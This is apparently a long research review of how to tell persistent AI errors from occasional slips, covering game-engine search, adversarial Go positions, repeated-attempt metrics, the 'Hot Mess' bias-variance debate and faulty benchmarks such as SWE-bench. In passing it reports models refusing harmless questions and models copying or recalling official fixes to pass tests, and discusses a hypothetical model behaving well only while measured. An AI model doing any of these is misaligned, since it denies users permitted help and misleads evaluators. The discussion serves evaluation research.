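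In Stockfish, more search could make up for a cruder evaluation. Stockfish was as strong as Leela with 400 visits when it used a neural network to evaluate positions and searched 81,000 of them per search. With an older, handwritten evaluation, it needed 4.1 million positions to reach the same strength, but its outputs then contradicted each other less often than those of the network version. When Fluri and colleagues cut the handwritten version back to 81,000 positions, that advantage disappeared.

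Passing these checks doesn't show that the scores are right. An engine that wrongly scores the Penrose position as a win for Black will probably score it as a win for White when the two sides swap places, and so pass the test. The rarity of failures also offers little protection against someone who looks for them. With 1,600 visits, differences above 0.75 appeared in 0.01% of random rotated positions, while a program that kept altering the most promising positions found them in 0.08% to 0.2% of cases.

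### Two meaningless stones

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, did something similar in Go. They added one stone, or one of each colour, to a position where the new stones did not change the best move. The judge was KataGo with 800 visits, given the original best move as a hint. An attack on a game succeeded if, in at least one position, the added stones led the program to choose a move that lowered its chance of winning by at least 50 percentage points.

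On 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself, attacks with up to two stones always succeeded against KataGo without search and at 25 visits, but succeeded in only 68% of games at 50 visits. Attacks with a single stone succeeded in 84% of games without search, 100% at 5 visits and 21% at 50. A very small search therefore didn't help, but 50 visits helped a lot.

KataGo can neglect an obvious move for a long time if its policy network rates the move as improbable. Under a search rule much like the adversary's, an untried move gets a bonus of about C · P · √N, where P is its probability, N is the number of visits so far and C is a constant. If the current favourite leads by Δ, the search first tries the neglected move when

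N ≈ (Δ / (C · P))²

With C = 1 and Δ = 0.3, the search first tries a move with a probability of 1% after about 900 visits, and one with a probability of 0.1% after about 90,000. If the network assigns a move a tenth of the probability, the search needs a hundred times as many visits before first trying it.

Changing the network's input took less computation than extra search. Lan and colleagues noticed that KataGo relied too much on which move came last, so they also ran it on the same board with the recent moves in a different order and averaged the two sets of probabilities. Without any search, this reduced the success rate of one-stone attacks from 84% to 58% and of attacks with up to two stones from 100% to 89%, a better result than 25 visits of search had achieved.

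The remaining errors were also harder for people to see. Lan and colleagues showed three amateur players a sample of the attacks. Given the original best move as a hint, the players could identify all the bad moves made by programs without search, but only 70% of those made by programs with search. Search had evidently removed many of the conspicuous blunders, leaving a larger share of subtle mistakes.

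Fifty visits is very little search for KataGo, so these attacks don't show that its errors persist when it searches extensively. The ring attack does show this, because it still won most of its games when KataGo searched for far longer.

### What a longer search lets an evaluator infer

More search usually fixes horizon errors, missed replies and neglected moves, though neglected moves can require a great deal of it. It often doesn't fix errors involving fortresses and dangerous rings, because the program misjudges nearly every position it reaches. The scores on the puzzle sets roughly show how well a rerun with more search can distinguish the two kinds of error.

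A hundredfold increase in search removed 50% of AlphaZero's failures on Hard Talkchess and 7% of its failures on the Penrose set. If an evaluator initially thinks an AlphaZero error is equally likely to resemble either kind, and the error disappears with that much more search, the odds are 0.50 / 0.07, or about 7 to 1, that it was of the Hard Talkchess kind. If the error remains, the odds are 0.93 / 0.50, or less than 2 to 1, that it is of the Penrose kind. Many of the errors that remain would disappear with still more search.

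With Stockfish, even if the error disappeared with more computation, the odds would be only about 1.6 to 1. The evaluator would learn more by changing what guides the search, for example by trying a differently trained engine or forcing the engine to consider the move it neglected. If the engine then rates the move as good, it could already evaluate the result and had only failed to search it. If it still rates its original choice higher, the evaluation is more likely at fault. Neither test would explain a bug like the one behind Deep Blue's random rook move.

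Leela's contradictions at 400 visits affect anyone who runs it at that setting, even if 3,200 visits would remove most of them. Users therefore need to know the error rate at the search budget they will have. The same applies to reasoning effort in language models. Developers also need the error rate at larger budgets, to decide whether to use more computation or change the training.

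## Whether an error is a stable gap or an occasional slip

A single screenshot of an error can't show whether the model fails the question every time or once in fifty attempts. Giving the model more computation is one test, since some errors disappear and others persist, as with chess engines, but two easier checks come first. Repeating the question in fresh conversations shows how often the error recurs. Asking slightly different questions that need the same ability, as Mirzadeh and colleagues did with the problem about Oliver's kiwis, shows how far the error extends.

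| | Variants mostly right | Variants mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Same question mostly right on reruns** | Occasional slip | The model may have memorised the original |
| **Same question mostly wrong on reruns** | Narrow gap, or a faulty answer key | Broad gap or missing ability |

A few reruns give only a rough idea of how often a model fails a question. If it fails with probability f, the chance that n reruns all succeed is (1 − f)^n. For f = 39% and n = 6, that is about 5%, so six correct answers in a row only make it unlikely that the failure rate is above about 40%. Ruling out a failure rate of 5% with the same confidence takes 59 correct answers in a row.

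Turning off random sampling can make an occasional slip look like a stable gap. If the right token has a probability of 49% and the wrong one 51%, software that always picks the likelier token will be wrong every time, even though a trivial rewording might reverse the result. Other parts of the test set-up matter too. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), which measures how results vary across reruns, also reruns the code that reads and grades the answers. It cites work by Hochlehnert and colleagues, who found that random seeds, formatting and even hardware can affect the conclusions of mathematical tests.

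### At least once or every time

Two measures summarise repeated attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, and pass^k is the probability that all k are. Programmers have long used pass@k, which makes sense when automatic tests can pick out a working program among several. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer service, where an airline's booking agent, for example, has to get every customer's request right and nobody filters out its failures.

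If a model attempts a question n times and succeeds c times, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. An evaluator then averages over all the questions. With five successes in six attempts, pass@4 is 100%, because any four of the attempts include a success. Pass^4 is only 5/15, or 33%, because 10 of the 15 possible choices include the failure.

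When every attempt succeeds independently with the same probability p, pass^k is simply p^k. A model that is right 98% of the time then gets sixteen answers in a row right with probability

0.98^16 ≈ 0.72

Real models usually do better than this formula predicts, because their failures cluster on particular tasks. In *τ-bench*, an agent handles requests from a customer played by another language model, and the grader checks whether the shop's or airline's database ends up in the right state. GPT-4o succeeded at about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt. If its attempts had been independent, it would have succeeded eight times in a row 2% of the time, but it did so about 25% of the time. It must have handled some tasks fairly reliably and failed others most of the time.

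Reruns can also reveal faulty questions. Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo, then manually checked every task with few or no successes for ambiguous instructions.

Average accuracy hides all of this. Suppose one agent always succeeds at 90 tasks out of 100 and always fails at the other 10, while another has a 90% chance on each task. Both score 90%, but pass^4 is 90% for the first agent and 66% for the second. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure the difference with an outcome consistency score, the average over tasks of

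(2p − 1)²

where p is the success rate on a task. The agent with fixed failures scores 1 and the other scores 0.64. A high score isn't necessarily good, since an agent that fails everything also scores 1, but it does mean that users can learn where the agent fails. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two sets of agent tasks and found that, over two years of releases, reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

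### How *Humanity's First Exam* chose its questions

The most thorough attempt to separate slips from gaps on easy questions is *Humanity's First Exam*, which both reruns questions and tests variants of them. Kelly and colleagues started from model errors widely shared on social media, expanded them into 500 trial questions and sorted these into 23 elementary skills, such as counting objects or putting a list in order. They then wrote 321 new questions, including a question only if at least one of five models from early 2026 failed it at least once in four attempts.

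This filter is loose. If each of the five models got a question right 95% of the time, the question would still pass with probability 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The exam therefore contains questions that models slipped on as well as ones they consistently got wrong.

Each question then got four variants that changed names, order or layout but required the same skill. In one family, which uses pictures of words in coloured letters, the original question asks for the colour of the second letter in each word, and the variants ask about the third letter, the vowels or the second consonant. Each variant also had to make at least one model fail, this time out of seven.

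Four people answered each original question using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. Kelly and colleagues kept a family only if at least three of the four people answered its original question correctly. They then removed families with ambiguities or wrong answers and cut one variant from each of the rest. This left 136 families of four, or 544 questions, 58% of which included a picture.

People answered 80.3% of the original questions correctly, and 90.8% of those kept after this selection. Some of that rise is automatic because the selection removed the questions people had found hardest. Reviewers attributed all the remaining errors to the people rather than to the questions.

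### Scores on one attempt and on sixteen

Eighteen models answered every question six times, without tools. The main measure is the probability that a model gets all sixteen answers right when it makes four attempts at each of the four questions in a family. The table shows the top five models and two others. Its last two columns are calculated from the published figures. The first is the score the model would get if its attempts were independent and equally accurate. The second is the chance that at least one of three more attempts at a question succeeds after one has failed.

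| Model | One attempt | All sixteen | All sixteen if independent | Recovers within three more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% | 6% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 65% | 41% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% | 34% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 59% | 37% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% | 32% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% | 29% |
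| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% | 48% |

The leading models almost never fail a whole family. The top eleven all had a 100% chance of at least one success in sixteen attempts. However, small differences in success on a single attempt become large differences in the chance of succeeding on all sixteen. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeds on 91.2% of single attempts, less than 7 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra, but it trails by more than 29 points when all sixteen attempts must succeed.

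The last column matters most to a reader who has only a screenshot of an error. When a model gets a question on this exam wrong, it would usually get it wrong on all three of three more attempts, and this is true even of the weakest model. The pattern is strongest in GPT-6.2 Astra. It rarely fails, and nearly all of its errors come from about a dozen questions that it gets wrong practically every time, so they are hardly ever occasional slips.

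Averaged over the 18 models, though, only about half of the shortfall from a perfect score on all sixteen comes from questions that a model failed in all six attempts. The rest comes from questions that it sometimes got right. These figures are compatible, because a question failed once in six attempts adds little to the total number of wrong answers but can still keep a model from getting the whole family right. A model may also fail all six attempts at a question it can sometimes answer. With a 39% chance of success on each attempt, this would happen about 5% of the time.

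### Narrow gaps that models share

Gemini 4 Carbon's errors tend to be concentrated in particular questions. If its attempts were independent, it would get four in a row right on the same question 84% of the time, but it does so 93.8% of the time. If the four questions in a family were then independent of each other, it would get all sixteen answers right with probability 0.938^4, or 77.4%, and its actual score of 80.5% is only slightly higher. A failure on one question therefore helps a lot in predicting the next attempt at that question but little in predicting attempts at its variants.

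The other leading models show the same pattern. For each of the top twelve, in 61% to 85% of the families where the model failed at all, it had failures on only one of the four questions and solved the other three on every attempt. Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail because they lack the underlying ability.

Whether an error counts as a stable gap or an occasional slip depends on how narrowly one defines the ability. A model that can count scattered coins but not overlapping keys could solve three pictures in a family and fail the fourth every time, yet by this test a single success is enough to class the failure as a slip. The exam has many such cases, with about 16% of the failures (counting each model and question once) involving something partly hidden, overlapping or drawn over.

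Different models also tend to fail the same question. In one family of questions about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one, with 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The other three questions together had 11 failures. Across families where at least three models failed, the worst question accounted for an average of 61% of the failures. If each model's failures had fallen on a random question in the family, that share would have been 43%.

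A wrong answer key could produce this pattern, although the audit was meant to catch such faults, and 30 attempts in the spatial family matched the key. More likely, models from different companies have similar weaknesses because they learn from similar data with similar methods. Users who check one model's answer by asking another then get less protection than they would expect from the models' separate error rates. If two models each fail 4% of questions, both would fail on 0.16% of questions if their failures were independent, but on 4% if they failed on exactly the same ones.

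### Where extra reasoning helps

About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). Of the 303 counting failures, 173 were off by one or had a single wrong element. The percentages are approximate because a language model assigned the causes, after reading one failed answer for each model and question. A second language model chose the same cause 84% of the time.

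In tests by Kelly and colleagues, more reasoning effort hardly helped with vision. Going from low to high effort raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score on all sixteen attempts from 55.1% to 97.5% in mathematics and symbol handling, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% in vision. Averaged over all the models, higher effort added 28.5 percentage points on questions about following several constraints, but only 1.9 on counting objects.

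The gain is probably so small because written steps can't restore a detail that the network failed to extract from the picture. It is therefore best to treat a symbolic error that appears only at low effort as a slip that more effort can prevent, while a visual error at low effort will probably remain at high effort. Models also differ widely in how much effort they need. Gemini 4 Neon did about as well at low effort as at its highest setting, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra fell from 92.4% at its highest setting to 74.3% at low effort.

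In 8% of the wrong answers, the model answered the familiar version of a question instead of the one it was asked. For instance, it gave the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed, or accepted a false premise. McCoy and colleagues' theory predicts such errors because the familiar answer is the more probable text.

The smallest models made a different sort of mistake, slipping while carrying out a simple procedure on text. They accounted for 111 of the 132 failures of this kind. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote a different final answer, so it is hard to attribute those failures to a missing ability.

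### What people found hard, and other limits

People and models had trouble with different things. On the original questions, before the set was narrowed to those people found easy, people were most accurate in vision (84%) and least accurate in mathematics and symbol handling (76%). On the final set, the models scored 83% in vision and 98% in mathematics. Across 19 skills, human and model accuracy correlated at −0.64.

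Part of this reversal may come from selecting questions that some model had failed. Models are very good at elementary text problems, so an author who wants to make them fail will tend to write a long or fiddly question, and people make mistakes on fiddly questions too. In vision, where models are weaker, a plain question is enough to make them fail.

Because of the same selection, the scores don't estimate how often a model blunders in ordinary use, where the rate is presumably much lower. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after question writing ended, so the scores are less likely to reflect only the weaknesses of the models used to build the exam.

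In about 5% of all failures, the model gave no answer, either because one of Anthropic's models refused a harmless question, which happened occasionally, or because Claude Haiku 5.5 ran out of output space, which happened in 2% of its attempts. Kelly and colleagues count these against the models, which is sensible for a user who needs an answer. Counting them as correct would raise Claude Opus 5.5's score on all sixteen from 63.0% to 67.4%. The higher number is more useful to an evaluator who wants to know what the model can see or work out.

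Faults in the answer key matter more for the highest-scoring models. A language model audited the answers marked wrong and flagged 3% as possibly correct. About a dozen questions account for nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors, so two or three undetected faults would noticeably change its score.

The human comparison is also weaker than the word "elementary" implies. Twelve of the 18 models beat the people's 90.8% on a single attempt, although the people saw only the original questions and not the variants. Nobody asked them to answer the same question four times, either. A person with an independent 90.8% chance on each answer would get all sixteen right only 21% of the time. The real figure would probably be higher, but it is unlikely to be 100%. Human errors here do look more like slips, such as leaving out a letter when listing the capitals in a sentence. At least three of the four people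 solved each original question in the final exam, but Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that met that condition. People never saw the variant that 15 of the 18 models failed, so it may be hard for them too.

### Bias and variance

Statisticians have an older way to separate stable errors from erratic ones. If a system gives a numerical answer y and the correct value is t, its expected squared error is

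E[(y − t)²] = (E[y] − t)² + Var(y)

The first term on the right is the squared bias, the squared error of the average answer. The second is the variance, which measures how much the answers scatter around their average. Suppose a picture contains four mugs. A model that always answers five has a squared bias of 1 and no variance. A model that answers three half the time and five the other half has no bias and a variance of 1. Both have the same expected error, but averaging many answers would fix only the second model.

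Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this split to ask whether capable models fail consistently or erratically. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

The sums run over all the questions. A value of 0 means that every error repeats exactly, and a value of 1 means that the average answer is right and all the error is scatter.

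The measure has a simple meaning when each result is just a success or a failure. Score a success as 1 and a failure as 0, with 1 as the target. For a question with success rate p, the expected error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Over many questions,

error-incoherence = Σ p(1 − p) / Σ (1 − p)

This is the probability that a second attempt succeeds, given that the first failed. Hägele and colleagues score programming tasks in essentially this way, using the results of automatic tests on the model's code.

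For multiple-choice questions, they want to know as well whether a model keeps choosing the same wrong option. They treat each attempt as a set of probabilities f over the options and write the correct answer as y, with all its probability on the right option. The expected error then splits into

D(y ‖ f̄) + E[D(f̄ ‖ f)]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and f̄ is a kind of average of the attempts. The first term, the bias, is the distance from the correct answer to the average attempt. The second, the variance, is the typical distance from the average to a single attempt. Two other ways of splitting the error into bias and variance gave similar results.

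### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models, all from 2025, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The questions covered science, general knowledge, programming and safety. In every setting, errors became more erratic as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

Harder questions make models reason for longer, so difficulty alone might explain why errors are more erratic after longer reasoning. To check, Hägele and colleagues split attempts at the same question into those with more than the median amount of reasoning and those with less. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but errors were considerably more erratic in the longer half.

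Long reasoning probably accompanies erratic answers because a model with no strongly favoured answer both writes more and reaches different answers on different attempts. The length itself doesn't seem to cause the inconsistency, since larger reasoning budgets slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. If this explanation is right, unusually long reasoning is a sign that a wrong answer may be a slip and that asking again is worthwhile.

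Averaging several attempts reduces scatter, as theory predicts. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's probabilities from up to 32 attempts at a science question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, while the bias did not change. An agent that has already deleted a file or sent an email can't go back and average several actions.

The effect of model size is much less clear. Among the Qwen3 models, which had up to 32 billion parameters, larger ones made fewer errors overall. The errors they did make were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions, but equally or slightly more erratic on the hardest ones, where the trend is noisy.

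Hägele and colleagues got a cleaner result from an artificial task, in which they trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, so they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it consistently. The networks had a single, exactly defined goal and thousands of perfect demonstrations, so it is hard to know how far the result applies to general-purpose models.

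### Objections to "incoherence"

Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objected that "incoherence" suggests a confused system, whereas the measure is only the share of error that comes from variance. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent, although it is hardly ever wrong. RobertM also argued that the results on model size were mixed at best and did not support the emphasis the paper gave them.

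Both points are right, and the research team accepted much of the criticism. In a reply to *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a member of the team agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested something like "cross-sample error-consistency". The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence", and Hägele and colleagues call the relationship with model intelligence "inconsistent" in their revised blog post. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, admitted that parts of the original blog post were sloppy but defended the paper and called its finding about task length "extremely robust".

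Sohl-Dickstein and RobertM still disagree about hidden goals. Sohl-Dickstein argues that a model secretly pursuing a wrong goal would fail in a consistent direction, so its errors would show up as bias. RobertM replies that such a model would behave well while anyone was measuring it. The reply seems correct on this point, since the split between bias and variance can only describe errors that occur during the test.

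A commenter also objected that good play can be random. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose each move at random a third of the time, and a measure that treats variation as error would penalise it. The objection limits where the measure applies but doesn't undermine the results, because Hägele and colleagues computed error-incoherence only for tasks with a definite target, such as a correct option or a set of tests to pass.

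*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* challenges the finding that longer attempts vary more. On a multiple-choice question, a short argument may support only one or two of the options, while a long one can make several look plausible. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, whichever model was answering. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out. The explanation is less convincing for the programming results, where longer attempts still varied more even though there were no options to choose from.

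Reruns can show that an error is erratic, but not why it happens. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests that an agent may lose track of something it read much earlier, fail to look up something it needed, or have all the relevant information and still choose badly. An evaluator can test for the first cause by repeating the earlier information just before the decision, and for the second by explicitly offering the agent a chance to ask for more. If the error persists in both tests, the agent probably had the information it needed and chose badly. The post predicts that losing track of information will explain most of the erratic failures in long tasks, which fits the finding about length, but it reports no experiment.

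## How misread errors have distorted capability assessments

Several well-known assessments of AI systems relied on errors whose causes nobody had yet diagnosed. Later work shows how inaccurate some of these assessments were.

### GPT-3 and the grape juice

In August 2020, cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and computer scientist Ernest Davis published a set of failures by GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, in *GPT-3, Bloviator*. One prompt described somebody with a bad cold who absentmindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell anything and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another story, GPT-3 had a lawyer with stained trousers go to court in a bathing suit. Marcus and Davis concluded that the model learns correlations between words "and nothing more".

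The writer Gwern Branwen had objected to this kind of conclusion a month earlier. *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), a discussion on the website MetaFilter, quotes Gwern's reminder that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". Gwern added that when GPT-3 seemed to fail, a different prompt or different settings nearly always worked eventually.

A model without the relevant knowledge is unlikely to write a detailed correct answer, but a model that has it can still fail because the prompt suggests something else. The juice prompt may have done that, since an author who mentions that a character can't smell a drink is usually hinting that something is wrong with it. Marcus and Davis's full results, published online as *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, show that with the same settings GPT-3 wrote that the drinker went to hospital when the added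 ingredient was bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant. It may simply have been writing poisoning stories. Marcus and Davis's own explanation, that GPT-3 wrote about a death because similar phrases often precede one, predicts much the same results. Neither explanation requires the model to have stored the false claim that grape juice is poisonous.

Asking directly is a better test, and Marcus and Davis also tried it. When they explained in the prompt that some mixtures are dangerous and asked GPT-3 to choose between "dangerous" and "safe", it chose correctly, but they argued that nobody can know in advance which wording will work.

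This success is also weaker evidence than Gwern's principle suggests, because a model that guesses gets a two-way choice right half the time. One correct choice can therefore at most double the odds that the model has the knowledge. If someone tries ten such prompts and reports the best one, a model that guesses independently each time has a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.5^10) of getting at least one right. Sampling proves that a model has the knowledge only if luck is a very unlikely explanation even after counting all the failed prompts. Luck could easily explain the word "safe", though it usually can't explain a long working computer program.

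Marcus and Davis were right about reliability. GPT-3 also used to give serious answers to nonsense questions, and users found a prompt that got it to reply "Yo be real" instead. When Davis tried a version of this prompt, GPT-3 gave that reply to some sensible questions too, and it answered "I don't know" to many easy ones. Someone who already knows which questions are nonsense can pick the prompt that makes GPT-3 look good, but most users don't know this in advance.

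Both sides relied on selected examples. *GPT-3, Bloviator* prints six failures and links to the full list of 157 runs, of which Marcus and Davis counted 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed. They had first tried the prompts on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped every prompt it handled well. The totals therefore can't be used to estimate an error rate, and Marcus and Davis call them "essentially meaningless", but they do show that GPT-3 often succeeded where the game's version had failed.

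In 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander tried six of the failed prompts on a newer GPT-3 and got four correct answers, one questionable and one wrong. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that retesting only failures can reveal improvement but not deterioration. It can also suggest improvement where there was none, because a model that gets every prompt right half the time, at random, would get about three of six failures right on a retest.

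Davis and Marcus then ran 80 prompts themselves and found that the success rate had risen only from 45% to 50%. The new version miscounted frogs on a log, which the old one had counted correctly. With so few runs, the true change could be anything from a fall of about 9 percentage points to a rise of about 18. They also graded strictly, counting one otherwise acceptable answer about eating soup as a failure because it suggested asking for a fork.

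Gwern was right that the failures of 2020 could not show what GPT-3 didn't know, and Marcus and Davis were right that nobody should have trusted its advice on mixing drinks. Marcus and Davis's broader claim, that GPT-3 had improved only a little on its predecessor GPT-2, has held up less well. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes retrying the examples from Marcus's earlier critique of GPT-2, all of which GPT-3 handled well. The retest also used only failures, in this case GPT-2's, but some of them would probably have recurred if GPT-3 had been no better.

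### A score that rose from 0.05 to 1.00

A cybersecurity test shows how much ability a poor set-up can hide. *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) presented a set of benchmarks from Meta, some of which required language models to find and trigger memory errors in small programs. The models scored badly, and the paper concluded that they "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states".

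The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, pointed out that human experts form a hypothesis, test it and try again. Their system, Project Naptime, let a model reason at length, use some of the experts' tools and make several separate attempts, each checked automatically. The best score on "buffer overflow" problems rose from 0.05 to 1.00, and the best score on "advanced memory corruption" problems rose from 0.24 to 0.76.

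The results for GPT-4 Turbo help to separate the effects of the set-up from those of repeated attempts.

| Set-up | Buffer overflow | Advanced memory corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, 1 attempt | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Original prompt, best of 20 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Naptime, 1 attempt | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Naptime, best of 20 | 1.00 | 0.76 |

On the buffer overflow problems, a single attempt with tools and room to reason did far better than twenty attempts without them. On the memory corruption problems, the tools made little difference with a single attempt but a large difference with twenty. A change that made the test detect crashes more consistently also raised the scores in the last column. With the original prompt and a single attempt, that change alone doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.16 to 0.32, so part of the model's apparent weakness came from how the test measured success.

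Counting the best of twenty attempts is reasonable here because a program can check each one and discard the failures. Letting the model use tools is also reasonable if the question is what somebody could do with it, since that person would have tools too.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's low scores on the buffer overflow problems may not show that it was simply too weak to solve them. The better set-up, Naptime, raised its best score in twenty attempts only from 0.19 to 0.21, as one would expect if the model were too weak. But the prompt had never told the models to look for a security flaw. Adding one sentence that said so raised Gemini 1.5 Flash, another of the smaller models, from 0.26 to 0.72, and Glazunov and Brand expected GPT-3.5 to improve as well.

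The new scores were partly inflated, because some of the memory corruption problems had an easy solution that their designers had not intended. After Glazunov and Brand removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 0.76 to 0.55.

Meta's conclusion may still have been right in 2024. Glazunov and Brand also thought that models would have to improve substantially before they could affect the daily work of security researchers, because much of that work is finding where to look in a large system. But the low scores were a bad reason for the conclusion, and a test that gave GPT-4 Turbo 0.05 on problems it could solve might also have missed a much more dangerous model. By 2026 the conclusion was out of date. *ExploitGym*, a benchmark built from 898 vulnerabilities in real software, including the Linux kernel, found that leading models could turn "a non-trivial fraction" of them into working attacks.

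### Correct solutions that graders rejected

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, consists of 500 reported problems from open-source Python projects. A model reads the report and the code and writes a fix, which software checks with tests the model hasn't seen. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose by only 6 percentage points, to 80.9%. That could have meant the models were approaching the limit of their ability.

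OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the problem report, so correct fixes that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the report. One report described a single bug, but the tests also covered two others that the original programmer had fixed at the same time.

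About 82 of the benchmark's problems, or 16%, are faulty. They matter more as models improve. If a model fails all 82, they make up 27% of its failures when it scores 40%, and 82% when it scores 80%. At the higher score, anyone who treats every failure as a weakness in the model will mostly be counting faulty problems.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, checked for wrongly rejected fixes and got what looks like the opposite result. Its *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 31 AI-written fixes that had failed the tests. They found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one of the 27 problems these fixes covered.

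The two results are compatible because the samples differ. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, and bad tests should be more common among those. METR's sample came from five models, including some weaker ones whose failures were probably genuine more often. A fix can also fail an unfair test and still be bad enough for a maintainer to reject.

Weak elicitation had lowered scores on the same benchmark. In February 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI gave the models better tools and changed their output limits in its own version. Scores improved significantly, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*.

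Some successes were also misleading. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, the tests required an option that the description didn't clearly specify, and the model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions from memory. The benchmark therefore overrated models that remembered the official fixes, while underrating those whose correct fixes were different.

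OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July after auditing that benchmark too, according to its *Separating signal from noise*. The company called almost 30% of the benchmark's tests "broken", according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 randomly chosen problems, found that the most common fault was tests that were too lenient. One problem asked for a way to register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supplied an email address, so a model could pass without solving the problem. The testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories, as The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports.

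Wrong answer keys also turn up in subjects where few people can notice them. Many developers compare leading models using Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, closely reviewed 99 of its physics questions and found 16 whose reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. One, about how long a material lasts under repeated stress, requires assuming a maximum number of cycles. The key assumes 10 million, but 1 million is equally standard, and a model that chose it would be marked wrong.

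Yeadon and colleagues kept 79 of the questions and corrected the answers to 14 of them. A physicist who answered all 79 correctly would have scored at most 65 (82%) by the original key.

A wrong answer key can also mislead anyone trying to diagnose a model's apparent error. Yeadon and colleagues took 50 sound solutions and asked seven language models to check the reasoning. When they told the models that a different, wrong answer was known to be correct, the share of solutions flagged as faulty rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the checker placed the supposed error in an intermediate step. The experiment didn't include human checkers, but a person who trusts the key could make the same mistake and report a weakness in physics that the model doesn't have.

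Three leading models wrote 154 solutions that reached the right answer, but 24 of these contained a mistake in the reasoning that grading only the answers would have missed.

### High scores on work that wasn't finished

In 2025, METR published an experiment in which open-source developers worked more slowly with AI. The result surprised METR and other experts, partly because the best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. People had taken those scores as a sign that the models could do much of a programmer's job.

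METR later tested that reading directly. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed fixes by five models from 2024 and 2025 and said whether they would accept them. They would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the automatic tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency among the reviewers. Some of the rejected fixes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which automatic tests can hardly detect. Others broke unrelated code or didn't solve the reported problem.

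METR tried to avoid blaming the models for faults in the procedure. It deleted leftover debugging files, because nobody had told the models to remove them, and asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests for the same reason. The maintainers also reviewed human fixes that their projects had already accepted years before, without being told who or what had written each one. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by the human one:

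adjusted rate = share of the model's fixes accepted / 0.68

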